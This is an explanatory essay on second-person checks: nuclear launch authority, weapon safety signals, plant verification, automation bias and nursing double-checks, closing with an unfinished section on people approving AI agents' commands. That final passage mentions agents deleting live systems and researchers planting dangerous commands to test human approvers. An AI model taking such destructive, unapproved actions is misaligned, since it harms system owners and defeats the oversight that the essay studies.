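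The argument for requiring a second official's consent is the same one Iklé made about the airman. A single person may be ill, drunk, enraged or badly informed, and the act can't be undone. Presidents don't go through the reliability screening that the Air Force requires of missile technicians. Military officers may refuse an order that is plainly illegal, but they would have to recognise it as illegal within minutes and defy their commander-in-chief.

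The main argument against requiring a second official to approve a president's launch order is that there may not be time. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and a missile from a nearby submarine can take much less. After the military detects and confirms an attack, a president may have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch before the American silos are hit. A second official might be asleep, out of contact or dead. National Security Archive (2019) traces the option of launching before the silos are hit, called launch on warning, to the late 1970s. Critics inside and outside government have long argued that it makes an accidental war more likely, but successive administrations have kept it.

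Supporters of sole authority add that requiring a second official's consent would give an enemy another person to kill or isolate. Allies who rely on American protection might also doubt that two officials would agree in time. And if the president had appointed the second official and could dismiss them, that official's consent might be a weak check.

Many reformers avoid the problem of time by limiting their proposals to first use, when no nuclear attack is under way. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the defence secretary certify that a first-use order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal. At a Senate hearing in November 2017, the political scientist Peter Feaver similarly distinguished cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military.

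That distinction removes most of the objection about time. A president who orders a nuclear strike when no enemy attack seems imminent has time to telephone a second person. It doesn't settle the intermediate case, in which intelligence suggests that an enemy is about to launch and the president wants to strike first. Requiring a second official's consent also doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. Both officials would probably hear the same briefing, and if it was wrong, they could both agree to a strike because of it. A second consent would therefore give much more protection against an unstable president than against a false warning.

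### Sagan's argument about extra guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) when American officials were considering larger guard forces at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that extra guards can make a site less secure, and gave three reasons.

Safeguards can fail from a shared cause. Every guard is also an insider who knows the site, and a guard who joins thieves can disable the protection that the other guards provide. The more people a site employs, the more likely it is that at least one of them will do this.

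People may also try less hard when someone else has the same duty. A guard who hears a noise may assume that a colleague is already looking into it. An organisation that believes its safeguards have improved may take more risks, such as moving weapons more often, until the added danger outweighs the added protection.

Adding guards who can each open a gate alone gives thieves more people to recruit. The two-person rule is less exposed to this problem at launch, because a second officer's key does nothing without the first and a plotter has to recruit both officers. This advantage is smaller in maintenance, where the second technician can also reach the weapon and could damage it while the first looks away. The Defense Department seems to recognise the danger, since its rules limit the number of people on any nuclear operation to the minimum the work needs.

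A commander can make people less tempted to rely on a colleague by giving each a separate duty. At a Minuteman control centre, both officers must authenticate the order, so neither can leave it to the other. But separate duties don't guarantee attention. The airline pilots Berman watched had clearly assigned monitoring duties and still left out checks.

Researchers on "high-reliability organisations", such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, put more faith in overlapping checks. They studied workplaces where accidents are rare given the danger of the work. On aircraft carriers, for example, several people watch each landing and any of them can stop it. They believe training and a habit of speaking up can keep extra checks effective.

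The nuclear record gives this view some support. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* and Rowan's *A Perfect Record* (2015) both report that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authority, despite many accidents and close calls. This is weak evidence for the two-person rule, because weapons also have coded locks and safety devices, and several decades without a disaster may partly reflect luck. Sagan argued that planners should look for these effects before adding more checks, not that extra checks always fail.

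### The 2007 flight from Minot

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The Air Force was retiring the missiles and wanted them flown to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. They hung from two pylons, six on each. All twelve should have had dummy warheads, but the six on the left pylon had nuclear ones.

Planners had changed which missiles to send, but the airmen in the storage building used an outdated paper schedule. They should have inspected every missile, which would have revealed the live warheads, but they did not. The crew that towed the pylons to the aircraft and the office that tracked the missiles also missed the error. Before take-off, a member of the bomber's crew checked only the right pylon.

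The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. It flew to Barksdale the next day and stood there for about nine hours before airmen noticed the six nuclear warheads on board. The warheads went without proper protection for about 36 hours, and nobody reported them missing. The missiles were not armed, so a nuclear explosion was very unlikely, but thieves would have faced far weaker security than usual.

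This wrong-target error was a mistake rather than a slip, because the airmen meant to move those missiles and did so competently. The two-person rule takes effect only when someone recognises that a weapon is nuclear. Several people were present at most stages, but they thought they were handling dummies, so they did not apply the rules for nuclear weapons.

Sagan's point about shared causes fits the case well. The later crews started from the same belief as the airmen in the storage building, so their checks were much less independent than they might appear. They probably also relied on earlier crews, since each could assume that the previous one had inspected the missiles, although the skipped checks don't prove that anyone reasoned that way.

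The evidence for greater risk-taking is weaker. Keeping live and dummy missiles in the same storage area was a risk, and confidence in the later inspections may have made it seem acceptable. But a 2008 Defense Science Board review put much of the blame on a long decline in the Air Force's attention to nuclear work after the Cold War. That decline would have weakened inspection even if there had been only one check instead of five.

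The case also does not show that fewer checks would have been safer. A crew at a different base, who had no part in the loading, eventually found the warheads by looking at the missiles themselves.

When the Defense Department flies a missile with a test assembly in place of its warhead, it requires a combination of methods to confirm that the assembly is not nuclear. Inspectors examine tamper-evident seals, check for physical or electrical features that distinguish the assembly from a weapon, and measure its radiation. An inspector with an out-of-date schedule might expect a dummy and check a marking too quickly, but the schedule would not affect the radiation reading.

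## Codes and unique signals in nuclear weapons

The two-person rule protects a nuclear weapon only while two reliable people are with it, so it can't help after the weapon is stolen or the bomber carrying it crashes. B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in North Carolina, Spain and Greenland during the 1960s. According to the National Security Archive, some of the weapons went missing, some broke up and scattered plutonium, and some were at risk of detonating.

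American engineers developed permissive action links to stop a thief or a disobedient officer from using a nuclear weapon, and unique signals to stop a damaged circuit from arming one. Most details of permissive action links are secret, but Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, has published a good deal about unique signals.

### A code held somewhere else

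*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook on nuclear weapons, defines a permissive action link as a device that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters a prescribed code. The people who guard and maintain the weapon don't have the code.

A coded lock keeps someone who has a nuclear weapon from using it without authorization. Around 1960, some American bombs in Europe were carried on allied aircraft, with an allied pilot in the cockpit and a single American sentry on the tarmac. These bombs had no coded locks, so a pilot who took off without permission would have had a working weapon.

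The lock must also resist guessing. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a thief who tried one every second would find it in about six days on average. If the lock disabled the weapon after ten wrong codes, the thief's chance of success would be 1 in 100,000. Some permissive action links limit the number of tries.

War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, explains that crews unlock the permissive action links on silo and submarine warheads before fitting the warheads to missiles. From then on, a different code protects the launch system instead of the warhead. Missile, submarine and bomber crews all need a code from outside before they can use their weapons.

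### Why an ordinary signal is not enough

In a modern American weapon, a barrier around the electrical parts needed for detonation keeps out stray energy. Power can get through only at switches called stronglinks, which engineers build to stay off in a crash, a fire or a lightning strike. A second component, the weaklink, fails under milder conditions and disables the weapon before a stronglink can fail.

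A unique signal is the pattern of electrical events that turns on a stronglink switch. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) describes its purpose as an unambiguous communication of intent to detonate. A steady 28 volts would be unsuitable because a crash could supply it by pressing a live wire against the switch's input.

In the early 1970s engineers considered choosing a waveform that no equipment associated with nuclear weapons had ever used, and forbidding designers to use it. To rely on this "forbidden format", they would have had to check how every component in the weapon system behaved in every kind of accident, in case one produced the waveform. They also couldn't find a waveform that no designer would ever want.

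The designers therefore relied on the order of many simple events. Each event is one of two kinds, such as a short pulse or a long one. A damaged circuit can easily produce either kind, but it is very unlikely to produce a long series in the right order. Spray and Cooper compare this to a maze with two paths at each junction. A correct event moves the switch one step forward, and a wrong one locks it.

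### The arithmetic of 24 events

The modern pattern has 24 events, each with two possibilities, so there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible sequences. If all were equally likely, an accident that produced 24 events would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of matching the pattern.

But accidents don't produce all sequences with equal probability. The layout of a cable or circuit board can make some events much more likely than others, and nobody can work out all these tendencies in advance. Suppose the pattern were 23 events of kind A followed by one B. If a damaged circuit produced A 23 times out of 24 on average, its chance of matching the pattern would be about 1 in 64.

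Designers reduce this danger by using 12 of each kind. If a circuit produces A with probability p, independently each time, its chance of matching the pattern is p^12 × (1 − p)^12. For this kind of fault, the worst case is a circuit that behaves randomly, producing A half the time, which has a chance of exactly 1 in 2^24, or about 1 in 17 million. A circuit that produces A three-quarters of the time has a chance of about 1 in 530 million.

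Designers balance the 23 pairs of neighbouring events as well as the numbers of A and B, so that AA, AB, BA and BB occur as equally as possible. Otherwise, a pattern with 12 of each could simply alternate A and B, and a live wire swinging between two contacts could complete it once the first event was right. With the pairs balanced, a fault in which each event depends only on the one before has at most about a 1 in 8 million chance of completing the pattern after a correct first event, by Spray and Cooper's formula. Designers also reject patterns with long runs, repeating cycles or symmetry.

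Using only two kinds of event also makes a unique signal harder to produce by accident. *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* (Cooper, 2002) compares a pattern of four events drawn from four kinds with one of eight events drawn from two kinds. Each is one of 256 possible sequences. If a fault made each event in the shorter pattern, A, B, C, D, always trigger the next, it would produce the whole pattern whenever it started with A, which has a 1 in 4 chance. In the longer pattern, A is sometimes followed by A and sometimes by B, so no fault of this type has more than a 1 in 216 chance of producing it.

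A crash could break the switch or let electricity bypass it, so even with a good pattern, the chance that an accident will turn on the switch is not 1 in 17 million. Since 1968 the government has required that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation be no more than 1 in a million per accident. Sandia's engineers decided that no single safety device could achieve this, so they used two stronglinks with different patterns and aimed for a failure rate well below 1 in 1,000 for each. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in a million only if the failures are independent.

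Spray and Cooper allow for a pattern being 100 to 1,000 times more likely to occur by accident than calculated. At 1,000 times, the chance would be about 1 in 17,000, which is still small compared with 1 in 1,000. They acknowledge that the choice of 24 events rests partly on engineering judgment.

### Why the switch allows only one attempt

An accident has very little chance of operating a stronglink that locks after one wrong event. A circuit producing random events has an even chance of getting the first one wrong, and it locks the stronglink after two events on average.

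A switch that can be reset remotely gives a persistent fault many more chances to produce the correct pattern by accident. Spray and Cooper describe how engineers accounted for an electrical fault that went uncorrected for 30 days. If such a fault generated one complete random sequence every second, it would generate about 2.6 million, and the chance that at least one matched a 24-event pattern would be about 1 in 7.

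One early stronglink had to be resettable because of the operational requirements of the time. Its designers used a pattern of 47 events, which has about 140 trillion possible sequences. The same imaginary fault would have about a 1 in 54 million chance of defeating it, again assuming random events. Unlike a switch that stays locked, a longer pattern does not end the attempts, and it only delays success if they continue.

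### Keeping the pattern out of the system

The length of the pattern gives no protection if the equipment connected to the weapon already stores the pattern. If an aircraft's computer held all 24 events in memory, for example, a single fault that made it read the wrong part of that memory could send the whole pattern in the correct order, whereas without the stored pattern an accident would require 24 correct choices.

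Storing even part of the pattern in communication equipment is also dangerous. Such equipment often corrects garbled messages, so if it stored the next expected event, it might change a stray pulse into that event. The switch would then never receive the wrong event that should lock it.

Spray and Cooper therefore give three rules for all equipment between the operator and the switch. It must send each event separately, store no information about the correct pattern, and treat every event the same way, without counting how many have passed. Engineers can check the second rule by asking which parts they would have to alter if the pattern changed, since those parts contain information about it.

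The pattern can instead be stored on a separate object, such as a memory key or a card, which the operator inserts only when the weapon is to be used. A reader then sends the events one by one. The stronglink also contains a version of the pattern, typically in steel teeth, but the teeth can only check incoming events, not send them.

Typing the 24 events of a unique signal on a keyboard invites errors, and a shortcut can undo the protection. One design that Cooper considers ill-advised turned eight keystrokes into 47 events. The machine generated most of the pattern itself, so much less had to happen by chance for the signal to be sent accidentally.

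Crews and technicians can't use the real signal for practice, because a computer might store it and still have it when someone connects a live weapon. They use a different, regular pattern to test whether events get through.

The rules on storage are strictest for the signal that expresses human intent. By contrast, the weapon often stores the pattern for its other stronglink in a device that senses the weapon's flight. That device should release the pattern only after it detects the expected motion, such as a missile's acceleration.

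### Intent, authority and correctness

A command can carry proof that no accident produced it, that an authorised person sent it, and that it is the right command. A unique signal provides very strong evidence that the command was not produced by accident, but no evidence that an authorised person sent it. The pattern is usually fixed and unclassified, so anyone who knew it and had the right equipment could send it.

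The code for a permissive action link provides evidence of authority because only authorised people should have it. That evidence depends on the code staying secret, since the lock will open for anyone who enters it. Secrecy does little to prevent accidents. Spray and Cooper note that encrypting a unique signal hides it from spies but does not make the weapon safer in a crash.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD 3150.2-M* (1996) has separate standards for preventing deliberate arming or launch without authority and for preventing inadvertent arming or launch. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) similarly treats safety, security and control over use as distinct disciplines.

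Both devices protect against faults, unauthorised acts and some slips, such as a knock on a panel, but not against mistaken commands. Like the launch crew's authentication, they would let through an order with the wrong target. The signal doesn't identify a particular weapon either, since several designs may share a pattern.

### Making sure that authorised use works

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never detonate otherwise. People in the field call this the "always/never rule". These requirements conflict because any lock that stops an unauthorised user may also stop an authorised one. If an attack destroys the radio link that carries the code, a loyal crew with a genuine order can't launch. A stronglink that locks after one wrong event will also lock if faulty equipment garbles a genuine signal.

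A commander who worries mainly about failing to launch may therefore keep the code where the crew can use it immediately. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force did this for years. His *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) recounts a conversation about the locks on Minuteman missiles with Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s. McNamara said he had personally made sure the locks were installed. Blair told him that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set them to all zeros and that everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," according to the passage as reproduced in the forum post *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*.

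Blair dated the use of the eight-zero code from 1962 to 1977 and thought the Air Force worried more about a delayed launch than an unintended one. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the House Armed Services Committee asked whether the code had been used. The military replied that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman. Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, adds that the reply described launch codes that were not stored in the control centres.

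In a rebuttal, Blair (2015) quotes a 1973 Air Force manual, which says that the eight code switches on the launch panel would "under normal conditions" be set to 00000000. This wording doesn't establish whether crews changed the setting in wartime, but Blair says that the launch checklist had no step for entering a code. The crew simply turned a switch to "enable". By March 1978, a new manual required crews to enter an unlock code first.

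According to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the command planned to remove the enabling code from the control centres so that one of the two officers could sleep on duty. Crews would then receive the code only in a launch order. The centres must therefore have held the code before the change.

This supports Blair's main point, that crews once had everything they needed to enable their missiles. The missiles may not have received eight zeros, though. The 1973 manual says that turning the switch made a "secure code" available for transmission, so the zeros may have been only a panel setting that released a different, stored code. In that case the military's denial could be true but misleading. Either way, the code gave no evidence that a higher authority had ordered the launch. Two officers still had to turn their keys, and a launch normally needed a second control centre,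 so the zeros did not allow one person to fire a missile.

Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command provide the Minuteman codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. The Air Force changes them every year. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes teams visiting the missile sites to do this, which took up to 20 hours and needed extra guards. MilitarySpot reports that in a later round, crews sent the new codes from their launch control centres, so maintenance teams no longer had to install them at each silo.

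## How much protection a second checker adds

A code or a unique signal can't show whether a command is the right one, so airlines, missile units and nuclear power plants rely on a second person to notice a mistake. How much that person helps depends on when they check, what they already know, and whether the first person's error makes them more likely to make one too.

### Checking in nuclear power plants

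Nuclear plant workers use three forms of checking: peer checking, concurrent verification and independent verification. The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) draws heavily on the commercial nuclear industry's methods for catching errors.

Peer checking is the least formal kind of second check. A worker about to open a circuit breaker asks a colleague to stand alongside. Before and during the act, both check that it is the right action on the right breaker. *Human Performance Tool Spotlight*, a practitioner's guide, describes the peer as someone who knows the task and has the worker's trust. The peer's check does not replace the worker's own.

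In concurrent verification, a written procedure requires a second person. According to the Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), the operator and the verifier should each identify the component for themselves and then agree on what to do to it. The verifier then watches the operator do it.

Independent verification happens after the action. The operator closes a valve and leaves, and later the verifier goes through the same procedure alone, finds the valve from its label and checks its position. The department wants the two people separated by time and distance so that nothing the operator did or said can influence the verifier.

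American regulators made a second check a general requirement after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that normally fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Emergency pumps started automatically, but two valves had been left closed, probably since a test two days earlier, and no emergency water got through until an operator noticed about eight minutes later. A presidential commission concluded that this delay did not significantly affect the outcome, though it added to the operators' confusion.

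The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its programme of improvements, NUREG-0737, in November 1980. Item I.C.6 requires plants to have an effective system for checking that staff have carried out operating tasks correctly. When equipment important to safety returns to service, a second qualified operator should check that its valves and switches are in the right positions. A plant may test the equipment instead if the test can safely prove that they are.

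The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 84-51* (1984) describes a further error, in which tags went on the wrong steam lines at the Turkey Point plant in Florida. On 14 April 1983 an operator received two tags with instructions to confirm that the valves on some new steam lines were shut and to hang the tags on them. Five days later the same operator realised that the tags were on the older steam lines, whose valves were closed. Those lines drove two emergency water pumps, and the third pump was already out of service for maintenance, so one reactor had been at full power with none of the three available.

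Inspectors found that some plants had not defined "independent" or "qualified" in their procedures. At other plants, the procedures did not make clear exactly what a person had to do before signing. At Rancho Seco in California, operators filled in log sheets for a backup generator and an emergency pump without making sure the entries were accurate. The generator was out of action for 29 hours and the pump for 66 without the control room knowing.

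### Why an irreversible act needs the check first

A later check would have worked well at Turkey Point, because the closed valves would have caused harm only if the reactor had needed emergency water. A colleague who walked the steam lines that afternoon could have found the error and had it corrected. Many errors in nuclear plants also leave time for a later check. A valve left in the wrong position on a standby system has no effect until an emergency, so staff have hours or days to find it.

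A later check of an irreversible command, such as cutting off an engine's fuel just after take-off, comes too late to prevent the harm.

For these reasons, the Department of Energy makes an exception to its preference for later checks. Technicians sometimes fit a jumper, a temporary wire that bypasses part of a circuit. If a misplaced jumper could shut down critical equipment, disable a safety system or start a machine that might injure someone, the department requires verification before and during the work. It also requires the verifier to be present when the finished job would not reveal an error. For example, bolts on a cover may need tightening in a set order to avoid damaging it, and nobody can tell the order by looking at the bolts afterwards.

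A verifier who checks while the operator acts is somewhat less independent. The Department of Energy describes a verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, check the label, operate the component and tick off the step. The verifier will naturally assume that it was all done correctly, though the operator may have misread the procedure or the label. The commands with the worst consequences therefore tend to get the type of check in which the second person is most easily misled.

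The two people can recover part of that independence if each uses the procedure to identify the component before either points to it, much as two pilots can each name the failed engine.

### The arithmetic of dependence

Dependence is how much the first person's error raises the chance that a second checker will also err. The standard method for calculating its effect comes from Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, who worked at Sandia, the laboratory that developed the unique signals. They wrote the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) to help analysts estimate how often people in a plant would make errors.

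Swain and Guttmann give five formulas for the probability that a checker misses an error the first person has made. In these formulas, N is the probability that a checker working entirely independently would miss the error. The table applies them to a first person who errs 3 times in 1,000 and a checker whose N is 1 in 100.

| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses the error | Value when N = 0.01 | Errors that get through per million acts |
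|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 30 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 179 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 454 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 1,515 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 3,000 |

The last column is the first person's error rate multiplied by the checker's chance of missing the error. At zero dependence, 0.003 × 0.01 gives 0.00003, or 30 in a million. At high dependence, 0.003 × 0.505 gives about 0.0015, fifty times as high. The first person alone would make 3,000 errors in a million acts, so a highly dependent checker catches about half of them.

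The error rate of 0.003 is realistic for a wrong-target error. The final edition of the handbook, from 1983, gives that figure for choosing the wrong control from a group that look the same except for their labels.

All five formulas have the form d + (1 − d)N, where d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One interpretation is that the checker shares the first person's error in a fraction d of cases and works independently in the rest. At high dependence, d is 1/2, so even a very careful checker will miss about half of the errors.

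Reducing dependence is therefore much more useful than finding a more careful checker. If the highly dependent checker became ten times as careful, so that N fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the number of errors that get through per million acts would fall from 1,515 to about 1,502. A checker who missed one error in five but worked entirely independently would let only 600 through.

### How far to trust the numbers

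Swain and Guttmann wanted a few levels of dependence between zero and complete. They chose 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 to give a normally reliable checker about a 5, 15 or 50 per cent chance of missing the error, and did not derive these values from measurements. An analyst must judge which level fits a particular pair of people from factors such as how close together they work, how soon one acts after the other, and how similar they are. Choosing "high" instead of "moderate" more than triples the result in the example above.

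The formulas are therefore best for comparing checking arrangements. They show why treating two people as independent can make a system look far safer than it is, but they can't establish that one airline's crew misses 15 per cent of errors and another's misses 50.

Newer methods are meant to explain the dependence as well as grade it. In a model published in 2021, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks analysts to identify how the first failure changes the situation for whoever acts next, and which cognitive failures it makes more likely. The model suits a case like Kegworth, where the first officer's answer changed what the captain looked for, but it still requires an analyst's judgement.

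The 1983 handbook also contains direct estimates of how often checkers miss other people's errors, and they are much less flattering than N = 0.01:

| Type of check | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check without written materials | 0.2 |
| Routine check with written materials | 0.1 |
| Special, one-off check when something has alerted the checker | 0.05 |
| Check that involves active work, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 |
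| Check by the member of a two-person team who reads out the procedure | 0.5 |
| Check of equipment on which the checker's own safety depends | 0.001 |

Swain and Guttmann thought each estimate could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. The estimates also rest largely on expert judgement, but the differences between them are plausible. An electrician making sure a wire is dead before touching it is likely to check more carefully than someone who has just found a hundred valves correct and expects the next to be correct too.

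The estimate for the two-person team, who stand together and work from one page, is almost the same as the one the formula gives for high dependence. A cockpit crew handles an emergency checklist in the same way. For routine tasks, the handbook counts no benefit from more than two checkers, so a supervisor should not expect a third signature on a form to reduce errors further.

The Department of Energy was more optimistic in 1993, reasoning that any operator can make a mistake but two are unlikely to make the same one independently. This holds only if their errors are independent. In its 2009 handbook, the department says human error "is not random" and is systematically connected to people's tools, tasks and surroundings. Two operators on the same shift share all of these, so a faded label that makes a 6 look like an 8 can mislead both.

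### Pilots and false fire warnings

Experiments with automated warnings show how people check claims from a usually reliable source. In one series, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots a false fire warning in a simulator. This situation is close to a real wrong-engine shutdown in both the source of the claim and its content.

In the first of these experiments, published in 1998, 25 pilots flew alone. During the flight, an electronic message reported an engine fire, but the engine's instrument readings were normal and the other signs of a fire were missing. Pilots shut the engine down anyway, though many had said they would want more than the message before doing so.

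When asked afterwards to explain the decision, about two-thirds of them remembered at least one more sign of fire that had not been there. Mosier (*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, 2009) calls this "phantom memory" and reports that it also appeared in a later experiment. She suggests that experience can make it worse, because practised pilots may see what they expect.

Another reason for a spoken confirmation to make pilots look at the panel again is that a pilot who falsely remembers a warning light will sincerely confirm it.

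In the 1998 study, pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, so it is unclear whether feeling accountable made pilots more careful or whether careful pilots tended to feel more accountable.

### Crews compared with individuals

Mosier's later experiment, published in 2001, used two-person crews of professional pilots, who made the same kinds of errors. It did not test pilots flying alone for comparison. Linda Skitka, another psychologist in the group, ran a parallel experiment with students to find out what the second person added.

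*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a computer task that imitated parts of flying. Participants used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. An automated aid announced when something needed a response and which button to press. The instructions made clear that the aid sometimes made errors but the gauges and map were always right.

An earlier experiment, with 80 students working alone, had shown that the aid both helped and harmed. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But on the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.4, while those without it missed 0.2. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.9 of its 6 false instructions. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing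 that it was right about 81 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94.

For the crew experiment, Skitka assigned 48 students to work alone and 96 to work in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and map, and had multiplication problems to stand in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six false instructions.

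On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six false instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) reports the same result, that crews and individuals were equally likely to err.

A person working alone obeyed a false instruction a little over half the time. If the two members of a crew had checked independently, and the crew acted only when both were fooled, it would have obeyed fewer than two of the six false instructions. A study with 48 crews would probably have detected a drop that large. In Swain and Guttmann's terms, the pairs behaved as if they were almost completely dependent.

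The students had several reasons to depend on each other. Both read the same false message at the same time, the co-pilot was busy with arithmetic, and only the pilot could press a button. Skitka also points to social loafing, the tendency of people to try less hard in a group than alone. Sagan feared something similar among guards at nuclear sites. The experiment can't separate these causes. The students also faced no danger, so an airline crew dealing with a real engine might take more care.

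Skitka also tried three forms of training and an on-screen reminder. Participants told that they *could* check the aid's instructions obeyed an average of 3.84 false ones. Those told that they *must* check obeyed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group learned about the two kinds of error people make with such aids and how to avoid them, and obeyed 2.59. The training did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect.

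It is understandable that the "Verify" prompt failed, since it appeared with both true and false instructions and so gave participants no reason to suspect any particular one. They could also ignore it without penalty, because the task didn't require them to report what the gauge showed.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals provide evidence from everyday work. A nurse who injects a drug usually cannot take it back, so many hospitals require two nurses to check details such as the patient, the drug and the amount before one of them gives the dose.

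*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. In the studies that reported this rate, nurses followed the rule for 52 to 97 per cent of doses. None of the 13 studies measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

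Most of the studies in the review did not record whether the second nurse checked independently, so the average may combine results from an effective method and an ineffective one. The review therefore doesn't show that double-checking is useless.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. The observers classed a double-check as independent if the second nurse worked without hints, and as primed if the first nurse shared information that might influence the second, such as by saying "I make it 2.5 millilitres, can you check?" A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

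Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made a primed check for 3,296 of them (92.5 per cent) and an independent check for only 36. The other 231 had an incomplete check or none. An inspector who counted signatures would have found excellent compliance, but would not have seen how few checks were independent.

Where the rules required a double-check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the result was consistent with anything from a 35 per cent reduction to a 21 per cent increase. Even a 35 per cent reduction is smaller than the halving that Swain and Guttmann's formula gives for high dependence. A second nurse may have had no chance to catch some of the errors, such as giving an injection too fast after the check was over.

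The results were better when double-checking was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses in this group, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those 416. A nurse who asks for a check may have a specific doubt, and the colleague may then look harder. Alternatively, nurses who ask for more checks may be more careful and make fewer errors anyway. The study did not assign nurses to double-check or not, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

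The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence would have helped. It did show that a rule requiring two nurses rarely produces two separate judgements. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, and nurses could have spent some of that time watching patients.

### How to make a second check more independent

The most direct remedy is to give the second person different evidence. Before starting a reactor, operators calculate how far they must withdraw the control rods for the chain reaction to sustain itself. In at least two incidents, nobody noticed an error in this calculation until the start-up was under way. The Department of Energy responded by requiring two independent calculations. If operators use a computer program, two people must work out its inputs separately, because the program will return the same wrong answer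 twice if both enter the same wrong number.

For valves, the department prefers a physical check to reading the control room indicator light, since a faulty sensor can leave the light wrong for a long time. The verifier tries to turn the valve a little further closed. A closed valve won't move, but an open one will move slightly, and the verifier then puts it back. If the operator and the verifier both read the light, the same faulty sensor can mislead them both, whereas checking the valve by hand doesn't depend on the sensor.

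Testing the equipment can also provide separate evidence, if the test covers the part that may be wrong. Running a pump in a loop proves that the pump works but may not prove that the valves on its main route are open. At the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, workers assembled a safety valve incorrectly, and routine tests did not reveal the error for more than 21 months.

The second person should also not know what answer to expect. When workers tag equipment that others must not operate, the department wants the verifier to identify each component independently from the procedure, the drawings and the labels. At Turkey Point, a verifier who only checked that the tagged valves were shut would have missed the error, because they were shut. A verifier who started from the procedure and looked for the new steam lines would have caught it, because there were no tags there.

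A second check can still fail if the procedure or drawing is wrong, because two people who each start afresh from the same bad drawing will end up at the same wrong valve. Where the consequences justify the effort, the second person can start from the purpose of the job and ask which pump the maintenance crew needs isolated. People with the same training may also share a wrong belief, and AI models built in similar ways may share errors.

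A checker also needs time. In an experiment that Mosier and colleagues published in 2007, pilots diagnosed faults from instruments that sometimes contradicted each other. When they had time, they responded to contradictions by looking at more information and rechecking it. When they had to hurry, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Contradictory readings worsened the effect of time pressure. Unless the procedure tells them to wait, a crew in a confusing emergency therefore gets the least help from a second opinion when they most need one.

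Finally, the checker must be able to refuse. In the department's procedure, a verifier who finds a discrepancy must stop immediately and tell a supervisor, not correct it, because the verifier may be the one who has made the mistake. A verifier who opened a valve they believed was wrongly closed could release steam onto someone working further down the pipe. The supervisor looks at the component and decides what to do.

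Stopping when the two checkers disagree is a good rule if waiting is safe, as it usually is before a deletion or a maintenance job. A crew with an engine fire can't wait for a supervisor, so the two pilots have to settle the disagreement themselves by rechecking the engine readings.

Independent verification takes effort, and plants do not apply it to every component. The department exempts a component if the wrong position would not affect the system, or if a reliable alarm would reveal the error at once. It also looks for another method if the check would expose the verifier to significant radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission heard complaints that independent verification took too long and showed a lack of confidence in operators. It replied that even the best operators occasionally make mistakes, and a second check is necessary where the consequences of a mistake would be extreme.

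## What happens when people approve AI agents' commands

An approval prompt makes a person the second checker of an AI agent's command before it runs, which is when irreversible actions must be checked. But in the best-known cases of agents deleting live systems, there is no public evidence that anyone read and approved the damaging command. So researchers have had to plant dangerous commands in tests to find out how well people check them.

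### GitLab's deletion by hand

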